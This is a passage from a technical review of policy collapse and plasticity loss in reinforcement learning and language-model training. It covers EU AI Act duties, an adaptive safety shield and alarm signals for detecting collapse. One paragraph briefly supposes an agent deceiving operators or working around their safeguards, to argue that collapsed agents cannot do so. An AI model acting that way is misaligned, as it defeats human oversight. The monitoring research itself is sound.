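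Training methods differ in how much change to the weights their policies tolerate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) added random changes to the weights of trained policies and recorded how large the changes had to be before half of 64 altered copies could no longer do the task. Policies from evolution strategies, which train by trying out randomly altered copies of a network, tolerated changes typically 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the definition of failure. Part of the sensitivity may come from the task. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, argue that in some control problems the return varies so irregularly with the weights that it has no gradient to estimate.

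A policy that keeps learning can change its behaviour while its score stays steady. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that one gradient update changed the preferred action of a DQN-type agent in about 10 percent of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000. In Pong, where the score had stopped improving and was arguably the best possible, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5 percent of states.

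Most of this churn is probably harmless. It was lower when the values of the best and second-best actions were further apart, so many of the changes probably swap actions of nearly equal value. Churn also helps agents explore. When Schaul and colleagues removed both churn and deliberate random actions from the agent's behaviour, performance collapsed in most games. But if someone approves a continually learning policy based on last week's tests, its behaviour may already have changed in many states.

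### Unfamiliar situations

Igl and colleagues provide the main evidence that performance in new situations can fall without a visible drop in training scores. In their image experiment, starting training on a small part of the data raised the final error on new images from 14.8 to 23.4 percent, but the error on the training images barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.18 percent.

The evidence for reinforcement learning is less direct. Igl and colleagues periodically trained a new network to imitate a PPO agent, then replaced the agent with it. The old agent kept learning during this time, but it changed much less than a policy trained from scratch would, so the new network learned from steadier data. On several games with randomly generated levels, agents trained this way did better on unseen levels. In Climber, a platform game, the score on unseen levels rose while the score on training levels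 did not, as one would expect if the old network had learned features that work only on familiar levels.

The damage had a different cause from the collapse on Phoenix. Igl and colleagues proposed that a network keeps using old features if they are useful enough, even when better ones are available. To test this, they trained classifiers on faulty data and then on correct data. Features that were nearly useless for the correct data did little lasting harm, so dead or saturated units were probably not the main cause. Moderately useful features, however, clearly reduced the final accuracy on new images. The damaged networks also relied on more feature directions, so a check for low rank would have missed them.

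Low rank does not reliably predict poor generalization either. Gulcehre and colleagues found that low-rank DQN agents performed better on altered screens than imitation learners of higher rank. The braking example shows how collapsed features could cause failures in unfamiliar states, but whether they do in practice remains to be tested. One test would be to compare checkpoints from the same PPO run, with equal scores but different ranks, on new levels or with added sensor noise.

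### The case against

There are good reasons to think collapse is mainly an engineering nuisance. A collapsed agent is usually easy to spot. On Phoenix it plays almost at random, and the ant that Dohare and colleagues trained with standard PPO ended up failing in every episode. Nobody would knowingly release such a policy. A frozen policy would harm users only if the damage from collapse were serious enough to cause accidents but slight enough to pass evaluation, and the best-documented collapses are far too severe to pass.

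Ordinary precautions also limit the harm from collapse. Engineers can evaluate checkpoints, release the best one and freeze it. If a later training run collapses, the released policy is unaffected, and they can restart from an earlier checkpoint, losing only computing time. If a system keeps learning after deployment, its owners can give it a fallback controller and switch off learning when performance drops.

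A collapsed policy is also incompetent, unlike an agent that skilfully pursues a harmful goal. Carrying out a plan, such as deceiving operators or working around their safeguards, requires different actions in different states, so an agent that responds to every state in the same way can't do it.

This argument is largely convincing for frozen policies, provided that the evaluation includes the dangerous situations and measures more than the average. The controller that never brakes would fail any test with an obstacle, but it could pass a test based on average reward over ordinary roads. The policies that Rahn and colleagues studied show that an evaluation based on average return can also miss fragility. Their remedy, examining the worst outcomes after small changes, fits easily into a release process.

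The precautions are less effective when a policy keeps learning in use. During training, a simulator computes the reward at every step, but in use the reward may be late or unavailable, so people may notice a collapse only through its consequences. Rolling back restores the old behaviour, but the policy may have kept learning because conditions had changed. If the ground has become slippery since the last checkpoint, for example, the restored policy will have been trained to walk only on the old surface.

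Harm also doesn't require a purpose. A car that brakes at random is dangerous whatever its goals are. A fully collapsed agent can't scheme, which is a good reason to treat collapse as a different problem from misaligned goals. But an agent can lose one ability and keep others. The language model that Hao and colleagues trained failed completely in one tool-call format and kept most of its skill in another. An agent that lost only its ability to recognize danger would still be able to use its other abilities.

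### Safety constraints and refusals

There appear to be no published measurements of whether a policy loses the ability to respect safety constraints earlier than other skills as its representation degrades. A direct test would track feature rank and constraint violations in the same training run or, for a language model, hidden states and the rate at which it refuses harmful requests. Moalla and colleagues measured game scores and simulated movement, but not violations. Liu, Chen and colleagues included a safety stage in their study of sequential post-training, and the model scored well on that stage's task although its effective rank had fallen. This is only weak evidence against the idea that any narrowing of features harms safety behaviour, because the model had just trained on that behaviour.

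The closest evidence on safety constraints comes from resets, which led simulated robots to commit more safety violations even as their returns rose slightly. This suggests that a policy can become more dangerous without its return falling. But gradual degradation may affect safety and performance differently from a reset, which erases a network deliberately.

Agents that fail to distinguish safe from risky states can also become too cautious. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN agent to cross a small island without entering the water, which ended the episode with a penalty. After early failures, the agent assigned low values to almost all states. It moved back and forth near its starting point to avoid the water and failed to reach the goal consistently. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to the agent's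 input, it explored more and learned to solve the task. Unlike a collapsed agent, which has lost the distinction between safe and risky states, the original agent had never learned it, but its behavior resembled that of the controller that always brakes.

### Speed of adjustment as a safety constraint

A policy that keeps learning may be unsafe simply because it adapts too slowly. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes restricting an agent's actions when conditions are likely to change faster than it can safely adapt. One network summarizes recent experience as a point $\hat\kappa_t$ in a space of driving conditions, and another predicts where that point will be ten updates later. The predicted distance, $A_t$, is the adaptation that the agent will need. Dividing it by the agent's capacity to adapt, $C$, gives a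 ratio that tightens the limit on acceptable risk:

$$\rho_t=\frac{A_t}{C},\qquad \tau_t=\tau_0-\lambda\max(0,\ \rho_t-1)$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the normal limit and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it tightens. If the predicted change is 0.6 and the capacity is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5. With a normal limit of 0.5 and a $\lambda$ of 0.2, the limit drops to 0.4. If an action's estimated risk exceeds the limit, a shield replaces it with the least risky acceptable action, or with a cautious fallback if no action is acceptable. The method can also penalize risky actions during learning.

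Tomashevskiy tested the method with a DQN agent merging into simulated traffic, with ten random seeds. Traffic density, the speed and aggressiveness of other cars, and sensor noise changed without warning. The table gives the average percentage of steps with a safety violation:

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
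| Ordinary DQN | 6.90 | 8.40 | 6.98 |
| Penalty only | 5.60 | 4.15 | 5.98 |
| Shield only | 5.10 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| Penalty and shield | 4.40 | 5.35 | 4.02 |

Every version had fewer violations than ordinary DQN. The combination did best just after a change, but its confidence interval overlapped with that of the shield alone, which did best on the other two measures. The experiment also provides little evidence about recovery from any single change. Conditions in this setting changed at every second step on average, so the first 1,000 steps after one change contained about 500 others. This probably explains why ordinary DQN had nearly the same violation rate in the early and late windows. Tomashevskiy did not fully analyse how well the agents drove, so it is unknown how much the added caution worsened their driving.

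The capacity $C$ is based on earlier driving, specifically the size of the changes after which the agent returned to an acceptable violation rate within a set time. Tomashevskiy stresses that $C$ is not a measure of plasticity. This matters for an agent at risk of collapse, because if it loses plasticity after the calibration, $C$ will be too high and the limit will tighten too late. Regular recalibration would help. The shield could keep working after the policy's features collapse, because it estimates risk from physical quantities such as the gap to other cars and the time to a collision.

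### What Article 15 requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, such systems include AI safety components in transport and in products such as surgical robots. The act regulates uses, so it covers a reinforcement learner only if its use counts as high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use and make systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which they may do with backup or fail-safe plans. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret robustness as resilience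 to disruptions in performance, which would include a policy's collapse during use. Article 15 doesn't mention feature rank or plasticity, and it sets no numerical limit on how far performance may fall.

Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loops that remain. A PPO agent that learns in use has a feedback loop in the ordinary sense, because its actions determine its next training data. It is less clear whether a collapsed policy's outputs are "biased" in the legal sense, so the general duty of consistent performance probably applies more directly.

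A provider must also decide in advance how the system may change. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes through continued learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. A provider probably could not include a collapse among these planned changes, but it could specify a minimum performance in dangerous situations and a return to the assessed version whenever the system falls below it.

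These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for systems built into products to 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The amending regulation (EUR-Lex) also narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks such as those to health. A learning controller that could cause an accident may therefore fall outside this definition if its provider intends it only to improve comfort or efficiency.

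## Which measurements warn of collapse in time

An alarm for collapse must fire early enough for engineers to act, not fire on healthy runs, and work better than watching the score. It has to do this while the outcome is still unknown, which is harder than looking back at a collapsed run and finding a measurement that moved beforehand.

### What makes an alarm useful

The lead time of an alarm is the number of training steps between the alarm and the collapse, so it depends on how collapse is defined. One of the dark-room agents that Yu Wang rewarded for predicting their next observation began to decline around step 45 and first scored zero at step 85. An alarm at step 40 would have come about 5 steps before the decline and 45 steps before the first zero score. The start of the decline matters more if a remedy works only before it, as seemed to be the case for withdrawing the prediction bonus.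 A later alarm may be enough if a good checkpoint exists.

Whether a lead of a given number of steps leaves enough time to respond also depends on how long each step takes. These runs took 18 to 24 hours for 150 steps, so a lead of 13 steps gave about an hour and a half to two hours. A training run for a small simulated robot may complete thousands of gradient steps in that time.

False alarms matter more when collapse is rare. Suppose one run in ten collapses, and an alarm catches every collapse but also fires in 10 percent of healthy runs. Out of 100 runs, it fires correctly in 10 and wrongly in 9. That's fine if an alarm only prompts an engineer to run a few tests, but not if it stops training automatically.

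A signal's false-alarm rate must be measured on healthy runs that were not used to set its threshold. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Zhaohui Geoffrey Wang, 2026) demonstrated this with 12 signals of pure noise, whose thresholds were just high enough to avoid false alarms on two calibration runs. On new runs, individual signals raised false alarms 4 to 58 percent of the time, and 98.5 percent of the time at least one of the 12 did.

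An alarm should also be compared with a fair baseline. In supervised training, this is the loss on held-out data, which takes little compute to measure and is very steady. In reinforcement learning, it is usually the score, which can be much noisier, giving an internal measurement a better chance of beating it. For example, Yu Wang measured each success rate over 32 episodes, so chance alone gave it a standard error of up to 8.8 percentage points.

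### The candidate signals

Most candidates are cheap because training already computes the numbers they need.

| Signal | What it can detect | What happened in known collapses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature rank | Features crowding into a few directions | Fell in PPO, but also in games where the score held | One matrix decomposition |
| Dead units | Units that carry no information about the batch | Nearly all units died in the worst PPO runs | Almost none |
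| Pre-activation norm | Growth that can saturate or kill units | Rose long before PPO's collapse, but also in games without one | Almost none |
| Variance of the policy across states | A policy that ignores its input | Fell while PPO's score fell | Almost none |
| Ratios beyond the clip limit | Updates that escape the trust region | Became extreme close to PPO's collapse, then returned to normal | None |
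| Capacity test | Reduced ability to fit new targets | Error rose sharply around PPO's rank collapse | A short separate training run |
| Entropy | Loss of randomness | Fell before some language-model collapses, but was high in collapsed Atari agents | None |
| Gradient size and agreement between minibatches | A missing or erratic learning signal | Agreement dropped right after deliberate disturbances | None for size, several gradients for agreement |

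Moalla and colleagues tracked most of these signals in PPO but did not turn them into alarms with fixed thresholds. Their results suggest that an alarm for steadily growing pre-activations would have fired in all six Atari games, and an alarm for declining rank in five, though the score collapsed in only three. The score might have collapsed in some of the other games with more training, so a few of these alarms may have been early rather than wrong.

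The signals that separate collapsed agents from healthy ones more clearly, such as the policy's variance across states and extreme probability ratios, tend to change late. The early signals are less clear, so they are better reasons to inspect a run than to stop it.

### Why high rank is no guarantee

Earlier work also cast doubt on rank as a predictor. In 2022, Gulcehre and colleagues found that low rank could accompany top scores and that the early drop in rank was harmless. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues found that none of feature rank, dead units or weight size was consistently related to plasticity across settings. In 2024, researchers including Lyle and colleagues also tracked feature size, but it can look stable while units die.

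These were experimental findings, and they left open whether high rank might at least guarantee that a network can learn. Jiuqi Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, proved that it doesn't. Their counterexample is a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and output weights $v_j$ that are all zero. For $n$ equally common inputs, the gradient for an output weight is

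$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_j(x_i)\,q_i$$

where $\phi_j(x_i)$ is the activation of unit $j$ on input $i$, and $q_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. With a squared-error loss, $q_i$ is the output minus the target.

A network can be unable to learn even when its features have a high effective rank. Suppose that 98 of 100 inputs each activate their own hidden unit and have a target of 0, which the network already outputs. The other two have targets of +1 and −1 but activate no units, so their features are identical and no change to the output layer can separate their predictions. Even if they shared an active unit, their errors of −1 and +1 would cancel. The hidden weights don't change either, because their gradients are multiplied by output weights of zero. The features have an effective rank of 98 out of 100, yet the loss stays at 0.01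 forever, whatever the learning rate. A wide enough network with random hidden weights would very probably remove almost all of that loss in one step.

In a second construction, for classification, half the inputs belong to each class, and every hidden unit has the same average activity in both. The gradient again cancels, even if no two inputs look alike, and the network's loss stays at the level of a coin flip.

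Rank fails here because it is computed without the labels. It measures how many directions the features occupy, but the task may depend on a direction that is missing. For example, an agent could have many features that represent the scenery and none that represent the bomb it must dodge. The constructions are deliberately artificial. Trained networks rarely have output weights of exactly zero, so we can't use these constructions to estimate how often high rank is misleading in practice.

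### Optimization readiness

Wang and colleagues propose measuring the gradient on the task the network has to learn. Their measure, optimization readiness, multiplies the strength of the gradient by its reliability:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{\|g\|^2}{L}\times\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+V}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient over the whole task, $L$ is the current loss, and $V$ is the average squared distance between a minibatch gradient and $g$. Suppose the squared length of $g$ is 4, the loss is 2 and $V$ is 12. The strength is 4/2, or 2, and the reliability is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. The readiness is their product, 0.5. If every minibatch gradient equaled $g$, $V$ would be 0 and the readiness would be 2.

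The measure gives a guarantee for the next step only. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the weights move, that step removes on average at least $\text{OR}/4\beta$ of the loss, given a suitable learning rate. In the example with a readiness of 0.5, this is at least 6.25 percent if $\beta=2$.

To test longer horizons, Wang and colleagues trained small networks on long sequences of tasks and saved a checkpoint after every five. They then checked how often each measurement correctly predicted which of two checkpoints would reduce its loss by a larger fraction on a new task. One sequence was a regression problem whose inputs changed slowly, and the other was digit recognition with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. These are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly for the next 10 gradient steps, where guessing would give 50:

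| Measurement | Changing regression | Shuffled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.8 | 90.5 |
| Effective rank of the features | 70.0 | 86.4 |
| 99% rank of the features | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Rank of the loss's second derivatives | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| Share of active units | 67.3 | 37.7 |

Rank was informative, especially on the digits, but readiness was better. The share of active units did worse than guessing on the digits, where networks with more active units tended to learn less. In the regression problem, readiness was still the most accurate measurement when Wang and colleagues estimated it from only 10 data points. On the digits, it needed more data to beat rank.

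Readiness has an advantage in this comparison because it uses the labels of the same task on which the networks are tested. It also predicts learning rather than a fall in the score. The experiments were all supervised, and the largest network had three hidden layers of 100 units.

The measure would need to be adapted for PPO because it divides by the objective, and PPO's clipped objective starts near zero on every batch. One could instead compute readiness on the capacity test's random targets, and a few gradient measurements might then replace the test's gradient steps. In GRPO, readiness could also be low because every answer failed, which makes the task gradient vanish whatever the state of the network.

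### When damage raises the rank

Zhaohui Wang fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on example answers and found that rank can fall harmlessly and can rise even when the model is severely damaged. The training was supervised and used no rewards, so the result is better evidence about the measurements than about reinforcement learning.

The study tracks two kinds of rank that are easy to confuse. RankMe and effective rank both turn the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the features into shares and take the exponential of the shares' entropy:

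$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}\ \text{ or }\ \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

RankMe uses each singular value's share of their sum. The effective rank in this study uses shares of the squared singular values, computed after subtracting the average feature vector. For singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the unsquared shares give 2.2 and the squared shares give 1.2, because squaring gives more weight to the largest direction.

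The difference can be very large in language models. In a middle layer of the original Qwen model, one direction carried 99.5 percent of the variance. The effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, while RankMe was 120. An alarm for low effective rank would have gone off even though the model was healthy. Rescaling each token's features to the same length raised the effective rank to 309.

After 1,000 steps of training on the same eight examples, the loss on held-out text was 75 percent higher than in healthy runs, yet the effective rank was 329, compared with 175 in the healthy runs. RankMe rose too. The leading direction's share of the variance had shrunk from about 13 to 9 percent, so the features had spread out. Using falling rank as the only warning sign would therefore have made the worst model look the healthiest.

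Setting the learning rate too high also damaged the model, but it lowered RankMe when the average feature vector was subtracted first. Without the subtraction, RankMe rose in two of three runs and fell in the third. Liu, Chen and colleagues had seen effective rank fall over successive stages of post-training, so neither a rise nor a fall is a reliable sign of damage in language models.

An obvious fix is to watch for movement in both directions. Zhaohui Wang trained three healthy models for 300 steps, then continued each in four ways: normally, with too high a learning rate, on the eight repeated examples, and on mathematics problems that shifted the model away from its original data. Because each model's branches shared the same healthy training, the damage had a definite starting point.

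The monitor followed five statistics of the features and accumulated evidence over time. For a rise, it updated a running total at every measurement:

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+z_t-0.5)$$

where $z_t$ is the distance from the healthy average in standard deviations. Three readings of 1.5 in a row bring the total to 3, while a single one followed by readings of 0 fades from 1 to 0.5 to 0. For a fall, the sign of $z_t$ is reversed. The alarm fires when any total passes its threshold. Each test set the thresholds on two of the healthy continuations and used the third to look for false alarms.

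The monitor caught all nine damaged runs within 60 steps, but a simple alarm on held-out loss, set at three standard deviations above its healthy average, caught them all within 30. The monitor beat the loss alarm by one 10-step interval in one run, tied with it in two and was later in six. It also raised a false alarm in each of the three healthy runs, while the loss alarm raised none.

The monitor did help to identify the kind of damage, because repeated examples pushed RankMe up and a high learning rate pushed it down. Each measurement took about 7 seconds, so measuring every 10 steps took up roughly 7 of the 9 to 13 minutes of each continuation. In large runs, where every step takes minutes, this extra time would hardly matter.

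The loss alarm can go off even when a model is improving at the task it is being trained on. The models trained on mathematics became better at mathematics while their loss on the original kind of text rose. Whether that rise counts as damage depends on what the model is for, so it can't be decided by choosing a threshold.

### Alarms with a better record

The best early-alarm result in reinforcement learning comes from the dark-room experiments. Yu Wang's rule raises an alarm once entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 0.95, and episodes last at least 95 percent of the permitted steps. An agent that is increasingly certain, predicts its surroundings almost perfectly and never finishes a task is probably in the dark room.

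Wang set the rule's thresholds on four collapsed runs, fixed them, and tested the rule once on 14 other runs. It detected all three collapses in those runs, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, and raised an alarm in one of the 11 healthy runs. That alarm may not have been false, since the run later scored below its baseline in a larger evaluation.

These counts are small, however. A rule that catches only half of all collapses would still catch all three one time in eight. One false alarm in 11 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 41 percent. Two of the healthy runs had also helped inspire the rule, and Wang did not score it on several later collapses.

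The lead times also slightly overstate the benefit of the rule, because they run until success settled at 6.5 percent or less, and someone watching the success rate would have noticed trouble before then. In the runs used to design the rule, its warning signs appeared 15 to 30 steps before the decline began, which is a more useful comparison but not an independent test. The rule is also specific to this failure and does not cover the larger models that collapsed while learning predictions through a supervised loss, because their episodes didn't run to the limit.

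Entropy alone would have done much worse. One healthy agent's entropy dropped to 0.095 while it was winning, and another's reached 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28 to 59 percent. Verma recommends a common rule of thumb, which is to intervene when entropy stays below 0.10 for about 10 steps, and reports from experience that such signals usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks. Verma presents the threshold as a starting point and gives no false-alarm rate. The rule could have interrupted both successful runs, depending on how long the dips lasted.

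Another of Verma's signals, a rising rate of badly formatted outputs, would have missed the dark room, because a collapsed agent made invalid moves 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a healthy one. The collapse was instead visible in the agent's behavior, since it visited 1.25 locations per episode instead of 4.6 and kept repeating the same action.

For strategy collapse, in which a language model loses its alternative ways of solving a problem, Huang and colleagues derived the Mirrored Entanglement Index:

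$$\text{MEI}=\frac{\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{G}v_i\big\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\|v_i\|^2}$$

The model writes $G$ answers to a problem. For each answer, $v_i$ is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores, which takes much less computation than a gradient for all the weights. The index is 1 if these vectors are all perpendicular to each other and $G$ if they are identical. Huang and colleagues used 16 answers per problem, so identical vectors would give an index of 16.

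They measured the index on two models before reinforcement training and set the alarm threshold three standard deviations above normal, at 1.013. In the GRPO run they show in detail, the index crossed this threshold early, well before its final surge and the drop in accuracy. The threshold is extremely sensitive, since with 16 vectors of equal length, an index of 1.013 corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about 0.0009.

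The threshold comes from models that had not yet started reinforcement training, so a run may cross it through ordinary learning as well as through collapse. The runs that stayed below it used the training method that Huang and colleagues designed to keep strategies apart, so they can't show whether ordinary learning crosses it. Stopping at an early crossing could also lose real gains, since accuracy kept improving for a while. On GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions, strategies can concentrate without accuracy collapsing. A false-alarm rate from ordinary GRPO runs that stayed healthy would make the index more convincing.

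Zhang and colleagues consider no single signal reliable, so they combine performance, gradient statistics and the optimizer's state into a small set of learned variables. In runs that collapsed, these variables drifted from their usual values before performance fell. The drift was larger when the researchers reversed gradients (8.35 on their scale) than after a jump in the learning rate (3.22) or after they added noise to the weights (3.60).

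But they found the drift by looking back over a fixed window before each collapse, which requires knowing when the collapse happened. They say they did not forecast failures. To use the combination as an alarm, they would have to fix a threshold and then apply it to new runs, including healthy ones. More signals also raise the chance of a false alarm, as the experiment with 12 noise signals showed.

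### A routine for one training run

Suppose a team is training a PPO agent on Phoenix and wants to detect a collapse before losing a good policy. Much of the routine below is inference, because nobody has tested it as a whole.

Before the run, the team should store about 1,000 varied screens and measure on the same ones each time, so that any change comes from the network and not from the game. The agent may later reach screens unlike these, so the team should also measure on recent play. Thresholds should also be chosen before the run, using earlier runs, with at least one healthy run kept aside to check for false alarms. An earlier Phoenix run may have collapsed late in training, in which case only its early part counts as healthy.

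After every batch, the training program can record the score, entropy, pre-activation norm, probability ratios and variance of the policy across states. Every 100 batches, or about 100,000 steps of play, it can also compute the rank and count the dead units. This should take well under a second for a table of 1,024 screens and 512 units.

Growing pre-activations are a good reason to save checkpoints more often, but they shouldn't stop the run on their own. A reasonable rule would be to pause the run when the rank stays in single digits for several measurements and there is a second sign of collapse, such as nearly all units being dead or the policy's variance across states falling towards zero. The brief drop in rank that some agents go through early on wouldn't trigger this rule. The score should have a separate alarm, because a policy can fail with its features intact.

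After pausing training, the team can run the capacity test on the current network, an earlier checkpoint and a fresh network, using the same targets and number of steps for each. It can also resume training from both the current network and the earlier checkpoint for a while. If both improve equally, the alarm was probably false. If only the earlier checkpoint improves, the current network has probably lost plasticity.

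Among checkpoints that play about equally well, the team should prefer one that also does well on screens or levels it hasn't seen, keeps its score after small updates, and can still learn. This requires keeping old checkpoints. Verma suggests keeping only a run's last two checkpoints on disk so that it doesn't fill up, and copying checkpoints to separate storage. The copies matter because damage that builds up slowly may already be present in both of the checkpoints left on disk.

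| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Record rank, dead units, pre-activations and ratios | Tested as measurements by Moalla and colleagues, but not as alarms |
| Use a fixed set of inputs and a healthy run kept aside | Tested in supervised fine-tuning, inferred for PPO |
| Pause when low rank and a second signal agree | Inferred |
| Compare capacity with an earlier checkpoint | The test is established, its use after an alarm is inferred |
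| Compare short continuations of training | Inferred |
| Check the score after small updates | Tested on simulated bodies for fragility, inferred for collapse |
| Return to a checkpoint and change the settings | Tried in one language-model run, inferred for PPO |

For a language model trained with GRPO, the most useful measurement to add is probably the fraction of groups in which every answer fails. In one dark-room run it rose from about 0.65 to over 0.9, while in healthy runs it fell to about 0.25. If the reward has several parts, the program should also record how much each part contributes to the spread of rewards within a group. Yu Wang's runs did not record this, though it would have directly measured the cause of the collapse.

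Verma also recommends tracking how far the model has moved from its reference version, measured by KL divergence, with a starting limit of about 0.5. A separate evaluation should determine the final checkpoint, since the training reward can rise while the model gets worse. That evaluation must use exactly the same prompt format as training, because a mismatch can look like a collapse. For a model that uses tools, Verma adds a check that one real request works from start to finish in the software that will run the model.

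### Once the policy is in use

These measurements were made during training, so applying them after release is also an inference. Which measurements are worth monitoring depends on whether the policy is still learning.

Feature rank on stored inputs can't change once a policy is frozen, but new inputs can still differ from those seen in training. Engineers can check whether units that were active in training are now silent, whether features lie far outside their earlier range, and whether clearly different situations now produce nearly the same action probabilities. Any of these could mean that the policy is receiving inputs it can't distinguish. Engineers can also compare the policy's actions with an independent source of information, for example by counting how often a car fails to brake when a separate sensor detects an obstacle.

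If the policy keeps learning, engineers can regularly test a copy of it on stored dangerous situations, away from the real system. For example, a driving controller might meet an obstacle at 5 percent of its decisions. If its probability of braking for an obstacle falls from 0.99 to 0.5, its average reward drops by only about 0.025, which could easily be mistaken for noise. On a stored set of obstacles, the same failure lowers the score by 0.49.

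Comparing the learning policy with the last approved version would reveal other changes, but many will be harmless, like most of the churn that Schaul and colleagues measured. An alarm that counted every disagreement would go off constantly, so it should mainly count those where the new action is much worse by the approved version's estimates, or where a mistake would be dangerous. When the alarm goes off, the system can switch off learning and return to the approved version while someone investigates.
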